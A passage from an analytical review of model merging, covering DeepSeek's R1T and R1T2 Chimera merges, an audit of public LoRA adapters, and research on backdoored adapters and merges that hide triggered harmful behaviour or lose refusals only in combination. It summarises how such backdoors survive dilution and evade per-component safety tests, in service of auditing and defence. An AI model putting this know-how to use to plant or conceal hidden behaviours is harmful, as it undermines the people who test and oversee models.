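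Here $\lambda$ is the merging coefficient, R1's share. $S$ is the set of tensors that the experimenter has chosen to merge, either all of them or only the routed experts. The number $d_l$ is the root-mean-square difference between the parents in that tensor, and $\delta$ is a cutoff. Suppose a tiny tensor has four weights, and R1's differ from V3-0324's by 0.002, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.002. Then $d_l$ is about 0.0016. A cutoff of 0.0015 lets the tensor into the merge, and a cutoff of 0.0025 leaves V3-0324's version in place. (The paper gives cutoffs as 1.5 and 2.5, presumably in thousandths.)

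Klagges and colleagues gave both parents equal weight and raised the cutoff step by step. At 2.5, most shared experts stayed unchanged from V3-0324, and above that the attention tensors did too. Benchmark scores held up until the cutoff reached about 3, where the merged model began to lose R1's routed experts as well. Answers kept getting shorter as the cutoff rose. The researchers concluded that R1's reasoning ability is largely in its routed experts and that V3-0324's other parts can work with them.

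R1T takes its routed experts from R1 and everything else, including the gates, from V3-0324. Each weight is copied from one parent, but the combination is still new because V3-0324's gates now route tokens to experts that were trained with R1's gates.

Over 97% of R1T's weights come from R1, although Klagges and colleagues describe it as inheriting "only" R1's routed experts. By their figures, the model has 671 billion weights, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. If the routed experts hold $E$ billion weights and the rest of the model holds $R$, then $E + R = 671$. Since eight of 256 experts are active, $E/32 + R = 37$, which gives $E \approx 654$. The split per token is much more even, with roughly 20 billion active weights from R1 and 17 billion from V3-0324. Either number could mislead someone trying to guess which parent R1T resembles.

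### Gradual changes and a threshold at 0.504

Before settling on this recipe, Klagges and colleagues built a series of merges with R1's share ranging from 0 to 1 and measured how the models changed. None of the merges was broken, and their "intelligence score", the average of scores on a mathematics contest (AIME-2024) and a general chat benchmark (MT-Bench), rose fairly smoothly with R1's share.

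Two other measurements did not change smoothly. The average length of an answer rose steeply around an equal mix. The other measurement involved the tags R1 places around its reasoning, the second of which marks the switch to the final answer. Klagges and colleagues forced every answer to begin with the opening tag and counted how often the model later wrote the closing tag. R1 always wrote it and V3-0324 never did. Merges with an R1 share of 0.504 or more usually wrote it, and merges with a smaller share generally didn't.

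The threshold was about the same when they merged only the routed experts, although those models gave shorter answers. So reasoning at length and marking where the reasoning ends, two behaviors that seem to belong together, responded differently to the same change in the merge recipe.

The paper does not explain the threshold. A simple possibility is that the model's internal preference changes gradually while its visible choice changes abruptly. Suppose the model's score for writing the closing tag, relative to the alternatives, rises linearly from −40 at an R1 share of 0 to +40 at a share of 1. Language models turn such scores into probabilities with the function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. At a share of 0.45, the score is −4 and the probability is 2%. At 0.55, the score is +4 and the probability is 98%. These numbers are invented, but any model choosing between two words will show some version of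 this effect.

Two merges with nearly the same coefficients can therefore behave very differently. An auditor who tested merges at 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50 might have concluded that the closing tag never appears, but it does appear at 0.51. Refusal might work the same way, since a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses or complies. Nobody has plotted refusals against R1's share, so this remains a guess.

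Results from other experiments differ on how common such jumps are. In *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025), merges of Alibaba's Qwen3 models also needed a critical amount of the reasoning parent to move from direct answers to long reasoning, while general abilities stayed fairly stable. *M2A* (2026) merged an agent model, which acts by calling tools and reading the results, with a reasoning model of the same size. The coefficient gave no reliable control under any of the four standard methods tested. Some merges stopped interacting properly with their environment, and their scores on a test of fixing real software bugs collapsed. *M2A* proposes a competing method, so its researchers had some incentive to look for the standard methods' worst settings, but such a collapse is hard to produce by selection alone.

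By contrast, *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) found that the depth of reasoning followed the coefficient closely enough for the coefficient to be used to control it. The main direction of variation in the models' internal states had a correlation of 0.974 with the coefficient. Behavior could still jump, as it does in the invented example, where the internal score also moves in a straight line. *The CoT Encyclopedia* (2025), which covers merges of models trained on multiple-choice and free-form questions, found that most reasoning habits shifted smoothly, but several switched over near a 50% mix. The sharpest changes came on mathematics problems, so the same merges could look smooth on one benchmark and abrupt on another.

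### Lost reasoning tags and the second Chimera

The tags also caused trouble in public use. Most of R1T's traffic went through Chutes, which hosts models, and OpenRouter, which passes requests on to hosts. In May 2025, the user SanityInMotion complained in the Hugging Face thread *Chimera not separating reasoning from response* that on both services the reasoning was arriving mixed into the answer.

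TNG replied that it had not changed the model. OpenRouter's statistics had previously shown one to three ordinary output tokens for every reasoning token, but about 50 since May 13. TNG suspected an upgrade of SGLang, the program that Chutes used to run the model. Another participant in the thread pointed instead to the chat template, the fixed text that software wraps around each message. TNG had copied R1's template, which already contains the opening tag, so the model never writes that tag itself and a program that searches the output for it finds nothing.

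Whichever explanation is right, users saw different behavior from identical weights. If TNG had audited R1T on its own machines in April, the results would not have fully described the service people were using in late May. An application that hides or filters a model's reasoning depends on those tags, so an audit should record the template and the serving software along with the weights.

TNG released a successor, R1T2, in early July 2025. It has a third parent, R1-0528, DeepSeek's May update of R1. According to the *DeepSeek TNG R1T2 Chimera* card on Hugging Face, TNG also merged smaller parts of the model separately, which it credits with fixing the tags. The fix is not quite complete, since the card recommends a setting for the "rare cases" in which R1T2 skips its reasoning step. Chutes also began using a dedicated parser to separate reasoning from answers when it added R1T2, so the new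 weights are not solely responsible for the improvement.

The card's benchmark results put R1T2 well ahead of the first Chimera:

| | V3-0324 | R1 | R1-0528 | R1T | R1T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (mathematics), % correct | 59.4 | 79.8 | 91.4 | 74.7 | 82.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science), % correct | 68.4 | 71.5 | 81.0 | 72.0 | 77.9 |
| Hallucination rate, % (lower is better) | 8.0 | 14.3 | 7.7 | not given | 5.5 |

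R1T trails R1 by five points on the mathematics contest, and TNG acknowledges in the model card that the gap is larger than it first published. R1T2's accuracy lies between its parents' on both knowledge tests, but its hallucination rate, the share of summaries that contain invented claims, is lower than any parent's. This improvement is welcome but surprising, and it falls outside the range of the parents' scores. A later section discusses whether anything can guarantee that a merge stays within that range.

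The published recipe for R1T2 is also less detailed than the one for R1T. The model card refers readers to *Assembly of Experts* for how the model was built, but that paper's experiments do not include R1-0528.

### Use from 2025 to 2026

Klagges and colleagues report that R1T was processing close to five billion tokens a day on Chutes in late May 2025. On June 25, TNG reported over three billion a day, nearly a billion of which came through OpenRouter. R1T was then the fifth most popular language model on Chutes and had processed more than 160 billion tokens in its first two months. TNG also used it as the default reasoning model for its staff.

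In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens processed on OpenRouter from November 2024 to November 2025. TNG's models processed 1.13 trillion, which put the company eighth among makers of open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), ahead of Moonshot AI and Google. The first Chimera appeared at the end of April, so TNG's models averaged about five billion tokens a day over seven months.

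The traffic has since disappeared. In 2026 OpenRouter's *DeepSeek R1T2 Chimera* (2025) page showed about 5.6 million tokens for one day, possibly an incomplete one, and OpenRouter has had no provider for R1T2 since May 30, 2026. A third Chimera, meant for storytelling and available only through Chutes and OpenRouter, came out in November 2025. OpenRouter's *R1T Chimera* (2025) page lists February 18, 2026 as the last day any provider served it. The weights of R1T and R1T2 are still on Hugging Face. Some users miss the models. In a discussion thread on TNG's *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera*, one calls R1T "the most obedient model" they have used, which might mean that it refused less often or that it followed instructions better.

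### Safety tests of the parents

Several groups had tested the parent models, and the results were poor. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 gave harmful answers to 30.0% of HarmBench requests, and to 72.5% after R1 itself had rewritten the requests as jailbreaks. *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) describes a test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania in which R1 failed to block any of 50 HarmBench prompts. Cisco's team used automated jailbreaks, which explains at least part of the gap between 30% and 100%.

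The best comparison of the other two parents is in *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), which used 120 harmful prompts and 96 jailbreaks. On the harmful prompts, V3-0324 scored 30.8% and R1-0528 scored 30.0%, where a higher score means more successful attacks. V3-0324 was much more vulnerable to the jailbreaks, scoring 66.7% against 39.6% for R1-0528.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, jailbreaks raised the share of unsafe answers given by DeepSeek-V3, the base model for this merge, from 17.6% to 36.4%. The paper also explains that DeepSeek's service runs the model with a separate filter, called a risk control system. R1 relied heavily on this filter, and together they rejected 79.8% of the jailbreak attempts. People who run the open weights themselves don't get the filter, and DeepSeek advises them to add a comparable one. Because the filter isn't in the weights, a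 merge can't inherit it, so the results for DeepSeek's filtered service don't show how safe R1T is.

Component audits thus provided adequate warning, although the *FlagEval Findings Report* appeared only in September 2025, after TNG had released R1T and R1T2. A reader of all the audits that autumn would have expected a Chimera to answer about a third of plainly harmful requests and a majority of jailbreaks. This estimate is rough because the audits used different prompts and judges, and because a merge can do worse than all its parents, as the three-parent Mistral merges discussed earlier did.

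### Safety tests of the merge

TNG published no safety results for the merged models. The benchmarks in *Assembly of Experts* cover chat, mathematics and programming. TNG's only comment on R1T2's conduct is in its announcement of the model (TNG, 2025), where it says it perceives R1T2 as "generally well-behaved and a nice persona to talk to".

TNG's model card for *DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera* covers risks, limitations and out-of-scope uses in two sentences, where TNG asks users to follow the guidelines Microsoft wrote for a different model, MAI-DS-R1. In the R1T2 card, TNG repeats the request and advises users in the EU to either check their obligations under the AI Act or stop using the model.

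MAI-DS-R1 is another derivative of R1, but it is not a parent of any Chimera, so its safety training and test results don't apply to R1T. Microsoft made it by training R1 further on 110,000 examples of safe behavior and refusal, plus about 350,000 multilingual examples on topics where R1 had shown bias. According to Microsoft's *MAI-DS-R1* card, it produced less harmful content than R1 on 320 HarmBench queries.

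Microsoft's warning against relying on the model for medical or legal advice, and its recommendation of human review and content filtering, are sensible for any model, including R1T. Other statements would mislead a Chimera user. For instance, Microsoft writes that MAI-DS-R1 "remains restrictive due to fine-tuning" on truly harmful requests, but R1T has had no such fine-tuning. A reader who follows TNG's link has to work out which statements still hold, without any test results for R1T to check them against.

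The only outside measurement of a Chimera's refusals comes from SpeechMap, a non-profit project that tests whether models will discuss politically sensitive subjects. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that, in SpeechMap's data, R1-0528 was DeepSeek's most strictly controlled release up to June 2025. TNG's model card for R1T2 also cites SpeechMap and describes R1T2 as significantly more reserved than R1T but less so than R1-0528. This fits the idea that R1T2 picked up some caution from R1-0528, its new parent.

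A model's reluctance to discuss politics is a poor guide to how it handles dangerous requests, though. Microsoft's training made R1 more willing to discuss blocked topics and less willing to produce harmful content. A merge could also change one of these behaviors without changing the other.

No one appears to have published a test of either R1T or R1T2 on harmful requests or jailbreaks. Such a test would have taken modest work compared with the evaluations TNG was already running. TNG averaged its AIME-2024 scores over ten runs of 30 problems, so that benchmark alone took about 300 answers per model, nearly as many as Microsoft's 320-query harm test.

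## A check of 80 public adapters before merging

TNG knew which models went into its Chimeras because DeepSeek had published and documented them. Someone who stacks adapters from Hugging Face may have only a search result and a short model card, so a component audit first has to establish what the component is. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) proposes two quick checks for this and reports how many public adapters pass them.

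### The two checks

Neither check runs the model. The first compares the base model listed in the adapter's configuration file with the model the user intends to run. The names have to match exactly, so an adapter for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fails if the user has Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The second check measures how much the adapter changes the weights:

$$N = \sqrt{\sum_\ell \lVert s\, B_\ell A_\ell \rVert_F^2}$$

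The sum runs over the weight matrices that the adapter modifies, and $s$ is the adapter's scaling factor ($\alpha/r$ in ordinary LoRA), so $N$ is the norm of the whole weight change. The first adapter in the earlier 2×2 example has nonzero entries of 0.1 and 0.2, so its $N$ is about 0.22. An adapter passes if $N$ exceeds 1.0.

The cutoff is a judgment call. Aharon and colleagues write that any value from 0.1 to 1.5 would admit the same four adapters to their merging experiment, but one of the four has a norm of 1.07, so the range ends there. That adapter, made for general language tasks, lowered the model's accuracy on school mathematics by five points when applied alone, so an adapter with a norm of 0.9 might also affect the model quite a lot. An adapter that fails this check makes only a small change to the model, but that change may still have an effect.

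### How the 80 adapters failed

For the survey, they searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, shuffled the results and took 40 for each model.

| Outcome | Llama-3.1 search | Mistral-v0.3 search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files did not load | 5 | 13 | 18 |
| Declared a different base model | 15 | 26 | 41 |
| Weight change too small | 10 | 1 | 11 |
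| Failed for no stated reason | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Passed | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Six of the 80 adapters passed, or 7.5%. The row for unstated reasons is each group of 40 minus the paper's other counts, and it would be larger if some adapters failed both checks. Searches for three other models gave similar pass rates: 4 of 40 for Llama-3.2-1B, 5 of 40 for Llama-3.2-3B and 3 of 40 for Qwen2.5-7B.

Most of the adapters that failed probably had correct labels, although the paper suggests otherwise by describing the 7.5% as the share that pass "for their declared base". The search was for Mistral v0.3, so an adapter that declares v0.2 and works on v0.2 still failed. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix and argue that people who pick adapters from search results run this risk. That's fair, but the figure then measures how often a careless download would go wrong, not how many public adapters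 are broken.

Many adapters are also available for the right base. Liu, Je and colleagues (2026), in *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, collected 958 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after removing those with missing licenses, wrong shapes or corrupt values, but did not screen out those with tiny weight changes.

The name comparison may also be too strict. The study's reference model is a copy of Llama-3.1 re-uploaded under another organization's name. Applied literally, the rule would reject an adapter whose listed base model is Meta's original, although the weights should be the same.

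### Why test results don't carry over to another base

Suppose an auditor tests an adapter $\Delta W$ on base model A, and a user loads it on base model B. The user's model is

$$W_B + \Delta W = W_A + (W_B - W_A) + \Delta W$$

The user has stacked two changes on A, the adapter and everything that separates B from A. The auditor tested the adapter on A, and B's developer presumably tested B without the adapter, but nobody tested the two together. A base mismatch is therefore a merge that the user doesn't know about. *LoRA-X* (2025) describes how, in image models, an adapter's dependence on one base becomes a problem as soon as the developer updates that base.

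The difference can be very large for refusals. Many models come in a pretrained version and an instruction-tuned version, and usually only the second has learned to refuse. In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary domain adapters, such as medical, legal and financial ones, to seven pretrained bases. The resulting models answered 69.8% of harmful prompts, compared with 1.4% when the adapters' training data also included safety examples. An instruction-tuned base supplies its own refusals, so the same domain adapter could look much safer on it. An audit record is therefore of little use unless it specifies which version of the base was tested.

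Merging an adapter can change its behavior even when the base model is the right one. Merging adds the adapter permanently to the base weights, which people often store in a 16-bit format called bf16. Near 0.01, neighboring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00002 to a weight of that size changes nothing. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared 51 adapters when merged and when kept as separate files. The standard required the two versions' answers to agree on at least 99% of 3,406 prompts and three main measurements to differ by at most two points. Agreement ranged from 92.4% to 99.1%, and only three adapters met the standard.

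A short behavioral test failed to identify an adapter made for a different base model. Aharon and colleagues ran ten short prompts with and without each adapter. The model's first choice of next word matched the base model's 80% of the time with the wrong-base adapter loaded, but only 60% of the time with a legitimate mathematics adapter, so the wrong-base adapter appeared to change the model less. Only the configuration file revealed the mismatch, and the information in that file comes from the adapter's maker and could be wrong.

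### Merging four adapters that passed

The main experiment adds four adapters to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine. All four passed both checks. The mathematics adapter has a norm of 16.6, about ten times that of any other. The table shows accuracy on 1,319 school mathematics problems (GSM8K), 164 programming problems (HumanEval) and 500 harder mathematics problems. The standard errors are about 0.013, 0.039 and 0.016, respectively.

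| Model | School mathematics | Coding | Harder mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Plain addition (all coefficients 1) | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| All coefficients 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| All coefficients 0.3 | 0.675 | 0.598 | 0.174 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.144 |

Plain addition lowered the school mathematics score by 10.5 points and the coding score by 18.3. Halving the coefficients brought mathematics back to its unmerged level but left coding 6.7 points below its own, a difference within two standard errors. The school mathematics score was lower with coefficients of 0.3 than with 0.5, which may be chance.

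Testing each adapter alone would have predicted the mathematics loss fairly well. The general language adapter lowers the score by 5.3 points, the mathematics adapter by 4.7 and the code adapter by about 2.2, while the medical adapter raises it by 1.6. Together these make a loss of 10.6 points, and the stack lost 10.5. Some of that agreement is luck, since each figure could be off by a point or two, but it suggests that much of what the paper calls interference is damage each adapter does alone. The same sum is impossible for coding, because only the code adapter was tested alone on coding, where it *lowered* the score by 3 points.

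The replication on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 gave less clear results. Two of the four candidate adapters were labeled as made for v0.1 and v0.2, which left a mathematics adapter and a general one. On school mathematics, the mathematics adapter alone raised the score by 2.9 points and the general one lowered it by 13.3, which predicts a loss of 10.4 points for the pair. Plain addition lowered the score by only 5.1 points, from 0.498 to 0.447. The methods otherwise ranked much as they had on Llama, with halved coefficients best (0.492) and DARE worst (0.419). The replication omits coding results because the test software gave the unmodified Mistral a score of 0.043, far below its published score of about 30%.

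An adapter's name does not reliably indicate its effect. In a search over coefficients that included negative ones, the best setting for the Llama mathematics adapter was −0.5. Subtracting half of that adapter while adding the other three scored 0.672 on school mathematics, seven points better than plain addition.

### One adapter and a 12-point difference

Two of the original Llama candidates failed the checks. One, advertised for code, has a norm of 0.02 and does practically nothing. The other, Llama-3-8B-Abomination-LORA, has a norm of 46, and its configuration file names Llama-3, although its Hugging Face page lists it as compatible with Llama-3.1.

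Aharon and colleagues reran the merges with these two included. With newer test software, plain addition of the four good adapters scored 0.615 on school mathematics instead of 0.603, so the baseline loss in this comparison is 9.2 points. Replacing the code and medical adapters with the two rejects raised the loss to 21.7 points. The wrong-base adapter caused nearly all of the extra loss. Adding it alone to the original four raised the loss to 32.7 points, while adding only the near-empty adapter raised it only to 9.6.

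This shows that the adapter causes the harm, but not that the base mismatch does. The paper does not report the obvious control, which is to run the same mathematics test with the adapter loaded on Llama-3. A weight change nearly three times as large as the mathematics adapter's might hurt arithmetic on any base.

Screening the adapters still helped more than changing the merging method. The experimenters also tried a method that removes any overlap between adapters before adding them. It improved on plain addition by 2 points, while leaving out the rejected adapters improved either method by 11 or 12. Published comparisons of merging methods that skip such a screen may partly reflect how well each method handles bad adapters.

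### Refusals when ordinary adapters are stacked

None of these experiments includes a harmful request, so the study shows how stacking affects skills but not refusals. The study describes the two checks as "necessary but not sufficient". An adapter that removes refusals or has deliberately hidden behavior passes both as long as it declares the right base model and changes the weights enough.

The best direct evidence on refusals is in *LoRI* (2025), a paper by Zhang, You and colleagues about a different adapter design. They trained four ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety. They merged these with equal weights and measured the refusal rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. The coding score is the share of problems the model solved at least once in ten tries.

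| | Harmful requests refused, % | Coding, % | School mathematics, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching adapter alone | 91.6 | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| Sum of the adapters' changes | 84.4 | 22.3 | 57.8 |
| Factors summed separately | 79.4 | 23.3 | 54.1 |
| TIES | 77.8 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| DARE | 74.1 | 53.5 | 48.9 |

The share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 8% to between 16% and 26%, although none of the merged adapters was harmful. TIES and DARE brought the coding score back up but did worst or nearly worst on refusals, so choosing a method by its coding results would have meant picking the least safe model in the table.

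The third row is a trap specific to adapters. Adding the factors first and multiplying afterwards gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1$$

The last two terms belong to neither adapter. In the earlier 2×2 example, the proper stack has rows (0.1, 0.3) and (0.2, 0). Summing the factors first gives (0.2, 0.6) in both rows, so the same two files produce a different change. An audit record for a stack has to specify which operation the software performed.

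Equal weights make the result harder to interpret. If each weight was below 1, the merge diluted the safety adapter, and refusals could have dropped even without any interaction between adapters. Dilution can also reduce harmful behavior. In *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025), mixing a safety adapter into a harmful task adapter cut a harmfulness score from 3.16 to 1.14. The next-best mix achieved only about a quarter of that reduction, scoring 2.64.

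A single ordinary adapter can weaken refusals, but the effect depends on the base model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) added a mathematics adapter to each of three instruction-tuned models and sent them 400 harmful requests. The harmful response rate rose from 48% to about 65% on Mistral. It fell from 20% to about 10% on Qwen and from 17% to about 8% on Llama, though the paper attributes most of that improvement to quirks in how the judges scored copyright requests. A general instruction-following adapter raised Qwen's rate from 20% to 28%. These tests used single adapters, so the results provide a baseline for a stack but don't show how it would behave.

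*Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that when five adapters are averaged, safety keeps 58.3% of its gain, while the other skills keep 64% to 80%. These numbers are weak evidence because they come from a simulator and pilot runs. Stacking can also bring out behavior unrelated to refusals. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) finds that merged adapters can make a model leak reasoning text into its answers, and traces the effect to conflicts in the final layers.

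### When reused adapters help

People accept these risks because they expect the combined model to be more capable. Liu and colleagues tested this on 62 tasks, with 100 examples per task. The base model's mean accuracy was 46.7%, and averaging 30 random public adapters raised it to 49.6%. Tuning the adapters' coefficients on the examples raised it to about 65%. But training one new adapter on the same examples gave 65.7%, and adding tuned public adapters to it gave only 67.5%.

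They then kept the new adapter but replaced the public ones with random numbers of the same typical size, and the result was 67.2%. Most of the public adapters' benefit apparently came from something like a smoothing effect rather than their training. Adapters trained on closely related tasks did help more than random numbers, but this advantage disappeared as the experimenters removed the most relevant ones.

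Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?*, using theory and controlled tasks. Averaging or selecting adapters often fails to combine facts that different adapters learned separately. It works better when the adapters' training sets share solution patterns, such as a way of reasoning or reusable code. An adapter may also hurt performance outside its own field. In *LoRA on the Go* (2025), adapters for creative writing, mathematics and medicine often scored below the base model on each other's tests.

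*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) merged adapters with random partners many times and recorded how often each one's skill survived. Skills that the base model already partly had survived most often, while the size of the weight change predicted little. Adapters that had survived every merge kept doing so whatever their partners, which the paper takes as a sign that robustness belongs to the adapter and not to the combination. If so, component audits would be easier, because an auditor could measure robustness once per adapter. The test is a little circular, because it selected adapters for having survived, and the skills were mostly single facts. If survival depends on what the base model can already do, refusal would be a hard case, at least on a pretrained base that has hardly learned to refuse.

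## Harmful behavior that component tests miss

Rahamim and colleagues found that some adapters keep their skills through almost any merge, and a harmful skill can presumably persist in the same way. Researchers have also deliberately made components that behave acceptably alone but harmfully together, whereas the loss of refusals in ordinary merges is accidental.

A tester who sends plain harmful requests to each component separately can miss harmful behavior that requires a trigger or the other component. If the behavior requires both, even a tester who knows the trigger won't see it until someone combines the components.

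Most of these studies report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs that produce the intended behavior. When that behavior is answering harmful requests, the attack success rate is the same as the harmful response rate.

### A hidden behavior that survives combination

In *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested a coding adapter for Llama-2-7B that also made the model mention Amazon in 85% of its answers to questions about OpenAI. With a clean coding adapter, the model never did this. The altered adapter scored 0.194 on a programming test, about the same as the clean one (0.198) and above the model without an adapter (0.174), so testing its coding ability would not have exposed the hidden behavior. A second altered adapter made the model's answers about Joe Biden more negative, cutting their average positivity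 score from 73 to 30 out of 100.

Refusal tests would have missed both behaviors because neither involves a harmful request. The triggers are everyday topics, so users would run into them and might notice a pattern. Users would be much less likely to use a made-up trigger phrase by chance.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) expanded this work in *LoRATK*, combining adapters that contain a triggered behavior with ordinary adapters that improve a model at some task. They tried three behaviors: answering harmful requests, insulting the user, and refusing everything. Used alone, the altered adapters showed the behavior almost every time the trigger appeared. The table gives the average success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after the adapters were combined.

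| Ordinary adapter's task | Simplest combination | Most persistent of the two recommended methods |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 55% | 96% |
| Medical questions | 85% | 98% |
| Programming | 96% | 99.6% |

The 55% is an average over five common adapter layouts, which ranged from 34% to 97%, so a test of one combination would be a poor guide to the others. On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, the simplest combination kept 69% on commonsense questions and over 96% on the other two tasks. Two methods tested on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct kept about 97%. Liu and colleagues warn against assuming the same results for hidden behaviors they did not test.

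These combinations sometimes performed worse on ordinary tasks. The programming adapter solved 43.7% of a set of problems on its own, but only 34% to 35% after the recommended combinations and 19% after the simplest one. Someone who compared the combined adapter with the original could have noticed a problem without knowing the trigger. The loss on commonsense questions was under three points, which is easy to overlook.

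In *JailbreakLoRA*, Wei, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied a single adapter that improves a model at several tasks but makes it answer harmful requests when a trigger appears. They report a 16% higher attack success rate than earlier adapters of this kind, and better task performance. Such an adapter is a problem even without stacking, and how much of its behavior remains in a given stack is a separate question.

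In *RogueMerge*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) merged full models, combining one altered model with several ordinary ones, and tested six merging methods and more than 170 merged models. With earlier techniques, triggered behaviors worked about 20% of the time after merging. Their technique raised this to 100%. They also made merged models more vulnerable to jailbreaks, raising the success rate from 20% to 80%.

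The jailbreak result doesn't depend on a trigger, and Zhang and colleagues concede that a tester using jailbreak prompts would measure the same success rate as an attacker. A version that responds only to a trigger would escape such a test unless the tester found the trigger. A competent audit can therefore find the weakness behind the 80% figure but would probably miss the one behind the 100% figure.

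### Dilution by clean models

Merging a model with clean ones ought to weaken a hidden behavior, and in 2024 this looked like a possible defense. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora, He and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging a suspect text classifier with several other models from public hubs. The other models did not have to be clean, as long as any hidden behavior in them used a different trigger.

Averaging four models equally gives each task vector a coefficient of 1/4, so the weight change behind a hidden behavior in one of them shrinks to a quarter of its original size. The weight changes behind useful skills shrink too, because the merging formula scales the whole task vector. How much of a behavior remains after this scaling varies, and some behaviors, like the closing reasoning tag in the DeepSeek merges, switch on or off with a small change in coefficient.

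Merging can partly dilute an adapter's behavior. When the 2024 Amazon adapter was merged with a clean one, the brand appeared in 55% of the relevant answers, down from 85%. Zhang and colleagues measured roughly 20% for earlier techniques, which is also consistent with dilution. They attribute this to how chat models produce text. A small shift in the weights often leaves a classifier's single label unchanged, but a chat model generates each token from the ones before it, so small shifts accumulate over the answer.

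Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported in *Merge Hijacking* that a merged model inherits a hidden behavior from one altered parent, whatever the other parents are. Chen and colleagues adapted the technique to make models answer harmful requests, but the merged models never answered more than 47% of triggered requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, the altered model answered 48% of these requests before merging and 47% after a Task Arithmetic merge with one ordinary model. Adding a second ordinary model to the merge reduced the rate to 5%.

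Adding clean models did not always help, though. On Gemma-2-9B, a TIES merge with one ordinary model answered 30% of triggered requests, and a merge with two answered 43%, more than the altered model's 35%. Each figure comes from 120 requests, so the rise from 30% to 43% is only about two standard errors. Chen and colleagues also adapted the older technique themselves, as a baseline for their own method, which did much better, so their adaptation may understate what the technique can do.

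The later results show that dilution is not an adequate defense. It weakens behaviors that nobody prepared for merging, but *RogueMerge* reached 100% where earlier techniques reached about 20%, and the methods recommended in *LoRATK* kept about 96% on Llama where the simplest kept 55%. On Mistral, the recommended methods kept 73% and 83% on commonsense questions and the simplest kept 69%, but even 69% is far too much for a defense to leave in place. A developer with a suspect model cannot know whether any harmful behavior in it was prepared for merging.

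### Harm that only the combination shows

In *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026), two adapters, each useful for an ordinary task, together remove most of a model's refusals. Ding tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B on AdvBench, a public collection of 520 harmful requests. With one adapter loaded, the models' harmful response rates stayed close to normal and were often 0.0%. Loading both raised the rate to 98.2% on Llama and 100% on Qwen. The requests contained no trigger or jailbreak wording.

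The 100% figure depends on the judge. Llama Guard 3 marked every Qwen answer as harmful, but HarmBench's own classifier marked 91.1%. The test requests also came from the collection Ding used to make the adapters. Rates were lower on HarmBench, whose requests were new to the adapters, and Ding gives the overlap as the likely reason for the difference. The harm still appeared mainly in the pair, so the main finding holds even if 98% to 100% is too high for harmful requests in general.

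Other tests of the single adapters would not have helped much. General-knowledge scores hardly moved, and the models refused only 0.4% to 3.0% of harmless requests. SafeLoRA, which checks only the weights, gave the two adapters scores mostly between those of a benign and a harmful adapter, without a clear gap. Ding also paired each one with an unrelated coding adapter, and refusals stayed near normal. Testing each new adapter with one standard partner such as this one, to avoid testing all pairs, would therefore have missed the problem.

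The effect also appeared with sets of three and four adapters on Llama, so a tester who checks every pair might still miss some harmful sets.

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reported a similar result for full models, under the name TrojanMerge. They altered two fine-tuned models in each of three families and merged each pair. The table shows harmful response rates on AdvBench and accuracy on MMLU, a 57-subject general-knowledge test. Each cell gives the figure for the original models, then for the altered ones.

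| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent, harmful responses | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
| Second parent, harmful responses | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
| Merge of the two, harmful responses | 1.9% → 71.9% | 3.1% → 81.0% | 24.0% → 85.4% |
| First parent, MMLU accuracy | 46.8% → 39.2% | 65.6% → 57.1% | 64.1% → 48.1% |
| Second parent, MMLU accuracy | 51.7% → 41.5% | 65.0% → 59.7% | 64.1% → 49.7% |

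The merges of the original models stayed at 1.9% to 24.0%, so merging alone does not explain the jump. Li and colleagues describe the altered parents as about as safe as the originals, citing the second Mistral parent as an example. That is fair for Mistral but wrong for three of the four Llama parents, which answered 23% to 29% of harmful requests, compared with 1% to 8% for their originals. Running the same test on the original and altered models would have shown the difference.

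Altered models are harder to detect without the originals for comparison. The unaltered Mistral models answered 22% and 25% of the requests, so an auditor whose fixed threshold allows those rates would probably accept the altered Llama parents too. If an uploader presents an altered model as a new fine-tune, the auditor has no original to compare it with.

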